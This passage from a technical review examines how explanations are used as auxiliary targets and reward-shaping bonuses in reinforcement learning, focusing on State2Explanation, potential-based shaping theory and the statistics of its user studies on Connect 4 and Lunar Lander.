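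*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test with reinforcement-learning agents. The agent moves through a grid world and sees only a small area in front of it. It isn't given the goal or the rules, and it gets a single reward at the end if it succeeds. An extra head predicts a short text that gives the agent's position, its goal, the next subgoal, whether the last action brought it closer, and what it is carrying. The labels come from the simulator, as in the earlier work, except for the "closer" label, which comes from the agent's own value estimates.

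The researchers compared this agent with one that lacked the text loss on 60 tasks, with 10 runs each. Both did well on the 15 easiest tasks, where the goal object was already present. The agent with the text loss did better on all 15 medium tasks, which required producing the goal object first, and on 40% of the hard ones. Neither agent could solve the other hard tasks or any of the 15 hardest.

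Nasir and colleagues then removed parts of the text on two of the medium tasks. The agent learned very little when the text gave only the goal and subgoal, but did well when it gave only the agent's position and the effect of its last action. On one of the two tasks, the complete text was somewhat worse than two shorter versions. The goal and subgoal are the closest thing in the text to a reason for acting, whereas position is a fact that the agent can't see directly and has to keep track of, so the text may have helped mainly by training the agent's memory. The experiments don't show that language made a difference, because they included no agent that predicted the same facts as numbers.

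The paper presents the predicted text as a readable account of what the agent believes. Its evidence is that the agent's internal representation contained more accessible information about things like the current subgoal. This supports the claim that the information is present, but not that the policy uses it. The study again involved no people.

### Later tests on language models and robots

Song and colleagues ran the most direct test on language models. A model with 8 billion parameters attempted a problem, received a critique from a much larger model and tried again. One version learned only from the rewards for its attempts, while another also had to predict the critique. The table shows how often each version's first attempt, made without a critique, was correct after training. For comparison, it includes a model trained on single attempts without critiques.

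| Task | Before training | Single attempts, no critique | Critique as input | Critique as input and predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 56.7% |

On two of the puzzles, providing critiques as input had almost no effect on the success rate of first attempts, while predicting the critiques more than doubled it. The odd-one-out experiments showed the same pattern. Binary Matrix was an exception, because critiques as input already produced most of the gain. The improvement in mathematics was small.

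Some of the benefit may come from the larger model's knowledge, which the critiques pass on. Training a model to predict only "correct" or "incorrect" would help show how much. The researchers didn't try this, but they did test such minimal feedback with another of their methods, in which the model learns from its own revised answers, and found that full critiques worked better.

Robot policies benefited less when they learned text and actions together. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, trained policies to imitate demonstrations that came with written reasoning, such as plans and the locations of objects. They tried several ways of using this text, none of which required the robot to produce it while acting:

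| Use of the text in training | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| Predict the text first, then learn actions | +5.4% |
| Learn to predict text and actions at the same time | +1.9% |
| Receive the text as input on some examples, without predicting it | +2.9% |
| Receive meaningless extra tokens instead, in training and in use | −3.8% |

Learning the text and the task at the same time is the closest counterpart to Lampinen and colleagues' method, and it had the smallest positive effect. Chen and colleagues suspect that the policy settles on a poor way of choosing actions before the text has improved its representation. In the odd-one-out task, agents learned much of the text before they learned the task. This could explain the difference, but the researchers didn't examine how their policies changed during training. Whether auxiliary prediction helps may therefore depend on when the network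 learns the text as well as on what the text contains.

Some researchers train language models to explain their own behaviour and measure whether the explanations are accurate. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model learned to explain its answers to one set of questions and, separately, to answer nonsense questions without explanations. It then explained its behaviour on the nonsense questions with 90.5% accuracy, and with 79.8% accuracy on nonsense questions it hadn't seen. This is a more direct test of whether explanations match behaviour than any of the auxiliary prediction experiments, but it doesn't measure whether learning to explain made the model better at the task.

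## State2Explanation: using explanations to reward the agent

Lampinen and colleagues' agents benefited from having to predict explanations. Das and colleagues' State2Explanation uses explanations to decide when the agent earns extra reward. A separate model matches each move with a sentence, such as "Play column 6 because it blocks the opponent from a win", and the agent gets a bonus for the concepts in that sentence. In Connect 4, agents with these bonuses needed about 200,000 fewer training steps or samples to win as often as agents without them. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, agents with the bonuses only matched those trained on the game's existing reward.

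Das and colleagues took the idea from the protégé effect, or learning by teaching. They cite research including a 1982 meta-analysis of tutoring and a 2016 paper reporting that people learned from explaining material to imaginary listeners on video, but not from writing to them. The connection is loose because one model supplies the explanations and a different program learns from the bonuses. Agents that have to produce the explanations themselves are closer to the protégé effect.

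### Three requirements for a concept

Das and colleagues define concepts more narrowly than Sreedharan and colleagues did. They set three requirements, which they illustrate with chess. A concept must come from human knowledge of the domain, which rules out "higher Q-value". It must relate to the goal of the task, as "king safety" does through its connection to checkmate, while "knight in A4" only gives the location of a piece. It must also apply to many combinations of state and action, as "checkmate" does. A list of where every piece stands doesn't qualify because it describes a single position.

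The requirement about the goal is the hardest to apply. A beginner at chess would read "Knight in A4" as only a location, but an expert might also read it as a judgement that the knight is badly placed, because knights at the edge of the board usually are. "Skull on left" also describes only a location, but in Montezuma's Revenge the skull's position determines whether the agent survives its next step.

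An explanation names all the concepts that apply to a move, if any. The definition does not require fidelity, so an explanation need not reflect the agent's own reasons for the move.

### Matching moves with sentences

Das and colleagues drew five concepts for Connect 4 from a 1988 analysis of the game's strategy: winning, blocking an opponent's win, making three in a row, making three in a row that the opponent has already blocked, and controlling the centre. Some of these can occur together, so there were nine possible combinations, including a neutral category for all other moves. The researchers wrote one fixed sentence for each.

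The *joint embedding model* turns moves and sentences into points in the same space, so that a move lies close to the sentence that describes it. For each move, the model receives the board before and after, whose difference reveals the action, along with which player moved and whether the game is over. One part of the network converts this information into 16 numbers. Another part reads the sentence word by word and also produces 16 numbers. If $d_i$ is the distance between the two points for training pair $i$, training minimises

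$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i - y_i)^2$$

The label $y_i$ is 0 if the sentence fits the move (an *aligned* pair) and 1 if it doesn't (a *misaligned* pair). At a distance of 0.3, an aligned pair adds 0.09 to the sum and a misaligned pair adds 0.49. Training reduces the sum by moving aligned pairs closer together and misaligned pairs farther apart.

Das and colleagues write that training maximises the distance between misaligned pairs, but their formula sets a target distance of 1. A misaligned pair at a distance of 1.5 would add 0.25 to the loss, so training would move the two points closer together. This hardly matters in practice, because the method only needs the right sentence to be nearer than the others.

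The training data came from an agent that had already learned to play well. The researchers sampled 327,638 of its moves and labelled them automatically with hand-written rules. The rule for a block, for example, checks whether a token has closed off the other player's three in a row. They paired every move with its correct sentence and the eight wrong ones, which produced about 2.9 million pairs. For Lunar Lander, they paired each of 323,507 moments of play with its correct sentence and five wrong ones, which produced about 1.9 million pairs.

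After training, the model places a new move in the space and retrieves the nearest sentence instead of generating text. Since each Connect 4 sentence stands for exactly one combination of concepts, the model in effect sorts moves into nine categories.

Das and colleagues adapted the design from *A Narration-Based Reward Shaping Approach Using Grounded Natural Language Commands*, in which Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019) matched game states in StarCraft II with commands. Their agent earned a reward for completing the subtask described in a command. According to Das and colleagues, that model also worked on commands it hadn't seen, as long as they were similar in meaning to familiar ones. State2Explanation replaces the commands with explanations so that people can read them later. This change makes no difference to the agent, because a bonus for "blocks an opponent win" has the same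 effect as a bonus for obeying the command "block your opponent".

### One Connect 4 move from board to bonus

Take the position from earlier, in which the opponent has three tokens in a row and needs only column 6 to win. During training, the agent happens to try column 6. The joint embedding model receives the boards before and after the move and computes the distance to each of the nine sentences. Suppose the distance is 0.1 for "Play column 6 because it blocks the opponent from a win" and at least 0.6 for all the others. The model retrieves the blocking sentence, and the program looks up its concept in a table of bonuses:

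| Concept | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Wins the game | 10 |
| Blocks an opponent win | 5 |
| Makes three in a row | 1 |
| Controls the centre | 1 |
| Makes three in a row that is already blocked | 0 |
| Neutral move | 0 |

The agent gets 5 points immediately, whereas the sparse reward would give it nothing for the block. If a move also made three in a row, the bonus would presumably be 5 + 1 = 6. After training, the same model can retrieve the same sentence for a person watching the agent play.

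The explanation determines which moves earn a bonus but not how large the bonus is. Das and colleagues found the bonus sizes for Connect 4 with a hyperparameter sweep, trying different sets of values and keeping one that worked well. They present the method as removing one of two rounds of trial and error in reward design, the one where a designer decides which moves deserve a reward. In their experiments, however, someone had already made that decision when writing the labelling rules by hand.

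### How accurate the model was and how fast the agents learned

On average, the Connect 4 model retrieved the correct sentence about 88% of the time, and the Lunar Lander model was right nearly every time. Neutral moves made up 49% of the labelled Connect 4 moves, so a model that always retrieved the neutral sentence would have been right about half the time. The Connect 4 model had the most trouble with blocks and with threes in a row that were already blocked. Das and colleagues suspect that these two concepts occur on more varied boards than the others. Errors about blocks matter because only a win earns a larger bonus than a block.

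The model had learned from an expert's moves, but it also worked well on the moves of an agent that was still learning. During the agent's training, the Connect 4 model retrieved the wrong sentence 13.9% of the time, only slightly more often than before, and the Lunar Lander model made almost no errors.

The agents used MuZero, an algorithm that learns to predict how a game will develop and uses those predictions to plan its moves. In Connect 4, Das and colleagues compared three versions of the agent. One received only the sparse reward, one also received bonuses through the joint embedding model, and one received bonuses directly from the labelling rules, without retrieval errors. The version with the joint embedding model learned faster than the one with only the sparse reward and about as fast as the one with error-free bonuses, so retrieval errors did little to slow learning.

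The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives it in two different units. The text reports about 200,000 fewer training samples, but the graph's caption reports about 200 fewer training steps. The caption's figure is probably in thousands, since a full run lasted around 400,000 steps and a difference of 200 would be too small to see. Even then, the two figures don't match, because the network learns from a batch of samples at each step. If the reduction was 200,000 steps, it was half of a full run, or about 15 of the 30 hours a run took on the researchers' desktop computer. In either case, the agents learned faster but reached a similar win rate.

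In the Lunar Lander experiment, Das and colleagues compared the agent that used the joint embedding model with one trained directly on the game's reward, which experts had designed to give feedback at every step. The two agents reached similar scores and landed successfully about equally often. The experiment did not include an agent with a sparse reward.

### Did the explanations make the difference?

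The Connect 4 result is good evidence that bonuses for blocks and threes in a row help a MuZero agent learn, but it provides little evidence about whether explanations do. If the researchers had replaced the nine sentences with the numbers 1 to 9, a model that sorted moves equally well would have given the same bonuses. Lampinen and colleagues tested the content of their explanations by having some agents predict irrelevant sentences. A comparable test here would give equally large and frequent bonuses for irrelevant features of the board.

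The labelling rules could also have assigned the bonuses without a joint embedding model, as they did for the agent with error-free bonuses. The model would be more useful in a game where nobody can write such rules. Das and colleagues suggest collecting concepts for such games from crowd workers or from experts who think aloud while they play, but they tested only games that had such rules.

The saving in training also leaves out some of the work the method requires. The joint embedding model needed several hundred thousand moves from an agent that already played well, and that agent had to be trained first. Finding suitable bonuses took further training runs. This extra work might be worthwhile if the same model could help train many agents, or if recordings of human experts could replace the expert agent.

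The Lunar Lander result is weaker evidence because the concepts came from the reward they were supposed to replace. That reward has terms for the lander's position, speed, tilt, leg contact and fuel use, and Das and colleagues turned each term into a concept, such as "brings lander closer to center". They also took the size of each bonus from the existing reward. A model that retrieves these concepts almost perfectly and applies the original values should reproduce the original reward, so the similar learning curves are not surprising.

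Even the near-perfect retrieval is less impressive than it seems. Lunar Lander has only 13 possible sentences, one of which is for the landing itself. The other twelve all state that the craft is moving closer to the centre, slowing down and reducing its tilt, although a real flight is unlikely to improve in all three respects at every moment. They differ only in which legs are touching the ground (four possibilities) and which engine, if any, is firing (three possibilities). The model's input includes the leg contacts, the engine use and whether the game is over, which practically determine the right sentence. Since position, speed and tilt appear in every sentence before landing, retrieval also doesn't help decide when to reward them.

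The explanations have limited fidelity to the agent's reasoning because the joint embedding model receives the boards but no information about the agent's network or planning. It would retrieve the same sentence for a beginner who played column 6 by accident. The bonuses create some connection, since earning 5 points for every block encourages the agent to value blocks, but the retrieved sentence can't show how much the bonuses influenced a particular choice.

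### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Bonuses can also teach an agent to do something other than the task. In a well-known case from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, the researchers at first rewarded the agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

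Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with an agent that moves along a line. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If it also earns a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so every round trip gains 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth forever collects more than one that finishes.

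The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent loses the progress it was rewarded for. Each position has a *potential*, written $\Phi$, that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, and the agent's bonus is the change in potential. A step forward still gains 2 points, but a step back now loses 4, so the round trip loses 2 points, as it would without any bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general rule. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the bonus is

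$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. To see why this *potential-based* shaping doesn't change which policy is best, add up the bonuses over an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. The first bonus is $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second, after discounting, is $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and its last term cancels the first term of the bonus before it. The same happens at every later step, which leaves

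$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\big)=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy starts from the same state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is fixed, but the agent can influence $\Phi(s_N)$, the potential of the state where the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this can change which policy is best. In his example, one ending is worth 100 points and has a potential of 10, while another is worth nothing but has a potential of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gets 100 + 9 = 109 for the good ending and 900 for the worthless one. Setting the potential of every final state to zero solves this. The bonuses then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ under every policy, so every return changes by the same amount and a policy that was best before is still best.

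The same result holds for single decisions. The best achievable Q-values satisfy the *Bellman equation*, according to which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. As Klassen shows, subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides and rearranging gives

$$Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

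where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible next states. This is the Bellman equation for the task with bonuses, and its Q-values are the original ones minus $\Phi(s)$. Within a state, that amount is the same for every action. In the earlier Connect 4 example, column 6 had a Q-value of 0.45 and every other column −1. If the position had a potential of −0.5, these values would become 0.95 and −0.5. Column 6 would still be better by 1.45.

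Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of bonus for moving between states may make a worse policy look best. Such bonuses aren't always harmful, but they come without a general guarantee. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent can earn positive bonuses on single steps of a loop but can't raise its total return by looping. The theorem is commonly misread to mean that loops earn no bonuses.

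Connect 4 has two players, so the best move depends on what the opponent does. Grześ reports that two research groups independently extended the result to such games. Potential-based bonuses preserve the *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

The existing Lunar Lander reward works largely this way. Its source code, *lunar lander*, calculates a score from position, speed, tilt and leg contact, and rewards the agent for the change in that score since the previous step. The agent earns 10 points when a leg touches the ground and loses them if the leg lifts off, so it can't collect points by bouncing on one leg. The reward doesn't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, because it leaves out the discount factor and replaces the reward for the final step with 100 or −100.

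### Could an agent profit from delaying a win?

The Connect 4 bonuses in State2Explanation are fixed amounts that the agent keeps. The agent earns 5 points for blocking a threat but loses nothing when the threat arises. The following calculation uses the published bonuses to show how this could change the best move, although Das and colleagues did not observe this failure.

Suppose the agent can win immediately in either of two columns, while the opponent threatens to win in a third. Winning now earns 10 points and ends the game. The agent could instead block the opponent's column for 5 points. The opponent can then fill only one of the agent's two winning columns, and if that move creates no new threat, the agent wins in the other column for 10 more. Blocking first therefore earns 15 points, 5 more than winning immediately.

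Discounting reduces the value of the later win. If the discount factor $\gamma$ applies once for each of the agent's own moves, the slower route yields $5 + 10\gamma$, which exceeds 10 whenever $\gamma$ is greater than 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it yields 14.

A potential could reward the same block without this side effect. Let $\Phi$ be −5 whenever it is the agent's turn and the opponent threatens to win, and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two routes compare as follows:

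| Reward | Win now | Block, then win |
|---|---|---|
| Win only, no other bonus | 10 | 9 |
| Fixed bonuses | 10 | 14 |
| Potential-based bonus | 15 | 14 |

Under the potential-based bonus, the agent gets 5 points for removing the threat, whether by blocking it or by ending the game. Winning now is better by 1 point, as it is without any bonus. The agent would also have lost 4.5 points when the threat arose, so it couldn't gain points overall by inviting threats and then blocking them.

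Whether the fixed bonuses would favour the slower route depends on the discount factor and on how the opponent's bonuses affect the agent, neither of which Das and colleagues report. In the example, the opponent also blocks a win when it fills one of the agent's columns. If its 5 points counted against the agent, the slower route would earn 5 − 5 + 10 = 10 points before discounting, the same as winning immediately, and any discounting would make the immediate win better.

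In the reported results, agents with the bonuses won about as often as agents without them. But the win rate wouldn't reveal this fault, because the agent in the example wins either way. Counting how often a trained agent passes up an immediate win could reveal it. The fault could do less damage here than in the bicycle example, because a Connect 4 board has only 42 cells, so no agent can keep collecting bonuses forever.

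### Other ways to shape rewards

Potential-based bonuses derived from language already existed when Das and colleagues designed their system. They report that Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used written instructions to produce such bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, so that the agent chose relevant actions more often. A concept such as "makes three in a row" could easily be treated the same way, by assigning a higher potential to boards on which the agent has an open three. The agent would then lose the bonus when the opponent blocked the row.

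Turning existing bonuses into potentials isn't always safe. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method that was meant to convert any reward of this kind, and a 2022 finding that the conversion can change the best policy. The researchers who found this proposed gradually reducing the bonuses so that they have no influence by the end of training. In State2Explanation, blocks would then earn 5 points early in training and nothing once the agent plays well.

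Preserving the best policy doesn't guarantee faster learning either. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the speed depends on the potential. According to Klassen, the ideal potential of a state would be the highest return the agent can achieve from it. Those values would make learning easy, but knowing them would mean the task was already solved. Concepts could provide a rough estimate, since a board with an open three is usually better than one without.

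In a test on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary ones, but that learning was much less sensitive to their size. Das and colleagues had to find their Connect 4 bonus values by trial and error, so that lower sensitivity could be more useful to a system like theirs than a small gain in speed.

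## State2Explanation: what the explanations taught players

In State2Explanation, Das and colleagues (2023) took the sentences that set the agents' bonuses and also showed them to novices who were watching an expert agent play, then measured whether the novices played better. They did in Connect 4, at least by the study's own score. In Lunar Lander, the full sentences made no difference, and only a heavily shortened version led to significantly better scores than no explanation.

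### Two rounds of games with an expert in between

Both studies ran online and took about 20 minutes. Das and colleagues recruited novices through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $5 each. Participants played two practice games and three scored games, watched the expert, and then played three more scored games.

In Connect 4, participants always moved first against a well-trained MuZero agent, and the demonstration consisted of three games. In Lunar Lander, the demonstration was a single flight. The lander's starting position and initial push varied from game to game but were the same for every participant.

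During the demonstration, participants stepped through the expert's moves one at a time. One group saw only the moves. A second group also read what the next move would be, and a third read the next move with its estimated value and the values of all the alternatives. The remaining groups read concept-based explanations. In Connect 4, one group got sentences from the hand-written labelling rules, which were always correct, and another got sentences from the joint embedding model, which was wrong about one time in eight. In Lunar Lander, where the model made almost no errors, one group got the model's full sentences and three got shortened versions.

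Each group had 15 people, for a total of 75 in Connect 4 and 105 in Lunar Lander. The researchers excluded another 9 people from Connect 4 and 13 from Lunar Lander for not finishing or, in Lunar Lander, for making no visible effort.

The researchers measured performance with the *adjusted task score*. For each game, they added up the rewards for the player's moves, using the same reward values as in the agents' training, and divided the total by the number of moves $N$:

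$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R(s_n, a_n)$$

The adjustment subtracts a player's average in the first three scored games from the average in the last three. A positive result means the player improved.

Unlike the Sokoban study by Sreedharan and colleagues, this design includes a group without explanations. All players watched the same expert, so the demonstration alone can't account for a difference between groups.

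### Better scores in Connect 4

The table shows the average change in score in each Connect 4 group. The last column is the effect size, Cohen's *d*, which is the difference from the group without explanations divided by the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. The paper doesn't give effect sizes, but they can be calculated from its means and standard deviations.

| What participants read | Mean change | Standard deviation | Effect size |
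|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.039 | 0.222 | – |
| The move | −0.041 | 0.114 | −0.01 |
| The move and all values | −0.104 | 0.346 | −0.22 |
| Concepts from the labelling rules | 0.256 | 0.318 | 1.08 |
| Concepts from the joint embedding model | 0.215 | 0.194 | 1.22 |

Only the two groups that read about concepts improved. The other three did slightly worse in the second round, so watching an expert play three games produced no measurable improvement. Even seeing the exact value of every column didn't help. An effect size of 1.22 is large. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random member of the group that read the model's sentences would improve more than a random member of the group without explanations about four times out of five. But with 15 people per group, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.4 to 2.0.

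Das and colleagues found significant differences overall (F(4, 70) = 8.56, p < 0.001) using an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. They then compared pairs of groups with Tukey's test, which requires stronger evidence for each difference because there are ten possible pairs. The group that read the model's sentences did significantly better than the groups that read nothing (p < 0.05), the move (p < 0.05) or the values (p < 0.01).

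The published means and standard deviations don't quite reproduce these figures. They give an F of about 6.4, which is still significant at the same level, but the difference between the model's sentences and no explanation falls from 3.08 standard errors to 2.75, just below the roughly 2.80 needed for significance in Tukey's test. The mismatch may arise because the tests used a different version of the score. The paper's appendix says the adjustment was only for visualisation and didn't affect the tests, but subtracting each player's earlier score would normally change the variation within groups.

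The discrepancy probably doesn't overturn the result. Tukey's test pools the variation of all five groups, and scores varied three times as much in the group that read the values as in the group that read only the move. When only the two groups in question are compared, the difference is 3.3 standard errors, which is significant even after a strict correction for ten comparisons, but the evidence for this central comparison is somewhat weaker than it appears from the printed figures.

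Das and colleagues also conclude that the model's retrieval errors did little harm, because its sentences helped players about as much as the correct ones. The group with correct sentences improved by 0.041 more, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −0.16 to 0.24. At the upper end, the errors would reduce players' improvement by nearly as much as the sentences increased it. A larger study is needed to determine how much harm the errors did.

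### Hundreds of sentences about one landing

The lander has to act many times per second, so a flight involves far more decisions than a game of Connect 4. The data for training the joint embedding model contains 809 landings among 323,507 moments of play, or about one for every 400. If the demonstration was a typical flight, participants who got an explanation for every action had around 400 sentences to read. Most of them must have skimmed, because the full 20 minutes of the study would have allowed only three seconds per sentence, and they also had eight games to play in that time.

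The sentences were also repetitive, because every one before the landing gave the same three reasons: position, speed and tilt. Das and colleagues expected this to be a problem and developed two ways to shorten the explanations.

*Information filtering* removes concepts that don't matter at that moment. Suppose the full explanation is that the lander should fire its left engine to get closer to the centre, slow down to avoid a crash and reduce its tilt. If the lander is off course and tilted, but its speed is not the immediate danger, the filtered version includes only the centre and the tilt.

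An expert in reinforcement learning decided what matters by looking at flights by a well-trained agent and noting where its behaviour changed. The agent began to correct its course with the left engine when its horizontal position reached 0.15, so that value became the threshold for mentioning the centre. The tilt thresholds were 0.01 in one direction and −0.05 in the other. Speed had no threshold because the researchers associated slowing down directly with firing the main engine.

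*Temporal grouping* combines the explanations for several steps into one. If the agent fires its left engine to reduce tilt, then its right engine for the same reason, and repeats both, the viewer reads a single sentence: "For the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt." A program finds these patterns in a record of the flight, so the grouping needs no thresholds.

The two methods reduce different things. The following example extends the same four steps to all the versions, assuming that only the tilt is beyond its threshold:

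| Version | What the viewer reads | Sentences | Reasons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | For each step, the engine to fire and all three reasons | 4 | 12 |
| Filtered | For each step, the engine to fire and the tilt | 4 | 4 |
| Grouped | The alternating pattern and all three reasons | 1 | 3 |
| Filtered and grouped | The alternating pattern and the tilt | 1 | 1 |

### Only the shortest version was significantly better

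In the Lunar Lander study, the full concept explanations were no more useful than the plain moves or the values:

| What participants read | Mean change | Standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.051 | 0.191 | – |
| The action | −0.049 | 0.136 | 0.01 |
| The action and all values | −0.067 | 0.211 | −0.08 |
| Full concept explanations | −0.043 | 0.192 | 0.04 |
| Filtered | 0.034 | 0.190 | 0.45 |
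| Grouped | 0.100 | 0.154 | 0.87 |
| Filtered and grouped | 0.156 | 0.182 | 1.11 |

The differences were significant overall (F(6, 98) = 3.67, p < 0.01), and here the published means and standard deviations give a similar F, about 3.5. The group that read filtered and grouped explanations did significantly better than the groups that read nothing, the action, the values or the full explanations. No other comparison was significant.

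The data support a weaker conclusion than Das and colleagues' claim that combining both methods is crucial. The group with both methods did not do significantly better than the group with grouping alone, and grouping alone already had a fairly large effect. Fifteen people per group are too few to detect such effects reliably. Even without correcting for multiple comparisons, a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the true difference is about one standard deviation.

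We can use more of the data by combining groups. Of the four concept groups, the two that read grouped explanations improved by 0.128 on average, whereas the two without grouping changed by −0.005, a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. The two groups with filtering improved by 0.095 and the two without it by 0.029, a difference of only 1.4 standard errors. The researchers didn't plan this comparison, so it's only suggestive, but grouping appears to matter more than filtering. That would make sense if the main problem was having to read hundreds of sentences.

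It's also uncertain why the shortened versions helped. Their brevity may have helped, but filtering also removes reasons that may not apply. A filtered sentence mentions the tilt only when a trained agent reacts to it, so it probably comes closer to the agent's actual reasons. With grouping, viewers also learn what the expert will do over the next few steps. Testing participants who read equally short sentences with randomly chosen reasons would show how much brevity contributes.

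The thresholds are another weak point. An expert read them off graphs for one game, and the limits for tilt differ between left and right. Nothing in the task seems to require that difference, so it may reflect the habits of one agent. Das and colleagues varied the thresholds and found that the values they used were near the point where moving them further had less effect on how many concepts the filter removed. The researchers acknowledge that testing the effect on learning, rather than on the text, would require other participants to read explanations made with other thresholds.

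### How many concepts can people use?

In an earlier study of image classifiers, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried to find a limit on the number of concepts in an explanation. They tested explanations that calculate a score for each type of scene from the objects in a photograph. In one example, a bed adds 4.2 points to the score for "bedroom", while a coffee table subtracts 1.5. Such methods often use hundreds of concepts.

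The 125 participants looked at photographs and chose which of four possible scenes they thought the model had predicted. Some had a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked the ones they could see in the photograph, while the computer updated each scene's score. Others saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each scene.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct scene |
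|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the concepts people marked gave the highest score to the scene the model had predicted. The researchers had selected photographs for which this method always works if someone recognises every concept. People scored well below 100% because they missed concepts or marked ones that weren't there. The concept groups did barely better than people who only compared photographs, and they took longer.

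Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, but their data don't show a sudden drop at that number. Recognition fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32, and the share of correct scenes hardly changed. The recommendation rests partly on participants' preferences. When they chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones matched the model more often, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. According to the supplement to the conference version, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), people with 32 concepts saw five photographs instead of ten because the full set was too long and overwhelming.

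The full explanations failed in Lunar Lander even though they stayed well under the limit of 32 concepts. The game has only eight concepts, and no sentence contains more than six. Participants also didn't have to find the concepts themselves, because each sentence listed the ones that applied. But 400 sentences with at least three reasons each contain at least 1,200 reasons, nearly all of them the same. In sequential tasks, the total amount of text over a whole run therefore matters as well as the length of each explanation. People in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study took longer when there were more concepts because they had to judge each one, whereas someone stepping through a long flight may be tempted to skip ahead.

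### Scoring without winning

The adjusted task score doesn't directly measure whether people won more games. In Connect 4, it averages the bonuses from the agents' training, such as 10 points for a win, 5 for a block and 1 for an open three in a row or a centre token. These include no penalty for losing. Three invented games show what this can lead to:

| Game | Points | Moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
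| Wins on move 10, after one three in a row and one centre token | 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 | 10 | 1.20 |
| Same game, but blocks on move 10 and wins on move 11 | 5 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 17 | 11 | 1.55 |
| Loses after 12 moves with three blocks, two threes in a row and one centre token | 15 + 2 + 1 = 18 | 12 | 1.50 |

The player who loses scores higher than the one who wins on move 10. The player who delays a win to earn points for a block scores highest, and these rewards could cause the same fault in an agent. The score also gives no credit for keeping the opponent from getting three in a row, but a player who carelessly allows it can earn 5 points each time for blocking.

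The group given the model's sentences improved by 0.254 points per move more than the group without explanations, or about 9 points over three games of 12 moves each. That is slightly less than one extra win is worth, but two extra blocks or nine extra tokens in the centre would also account for it. The paper doesn't report how many games the participants won, so we can't tell which it was.

Wins alone would have been a poor measure, because novices facing a well-trained MuZero agent probably lost most of their games, and a win count over three games would have been too coarse to show much progress. Blocking and making threes are also sensible moves that a teacher would look for in a beginner. But the concept explanations name exactly the moves that earn points, so the groups that read them were, in effect, told how points were earned, while the other groups had to guess. A fairer test would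 have used a measure that didn't come from the same list, such as the number of moves before a loss, the win rate against a weaker opponent, or how often a strong program would have chosen the same column.

The Lunar Lander score is less open to this objection because it uses the game's standard reward, which includes 100 points for a landing, although the concepts in the explanations come from that reward too. However, the score is divided by the number of actions, so a player who hovers for longer before crashing can score better. A crash loses 100 points, which is 1 point per action in a flight of 100 actions but only 0.25 in a flight of 400. Even if the main engine fired at every one of the 300 extra steps, which deducts 0.3 points each time, the average loss would be only 0.48. The number of successful landings would have been a simple check, but the paper doesn't report it for the participants.

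### Everyone thought they had improved

After the last game, participants rated on a five-point scale whether their performance had improved after watching the expert. Those who had read explanations also rated whether these had helped them understand the game. People in every group tended to agree with the statements they rated, including in groups whose average scores had fallen. These ratings alone would therefore have made every type of explanation look helpful.

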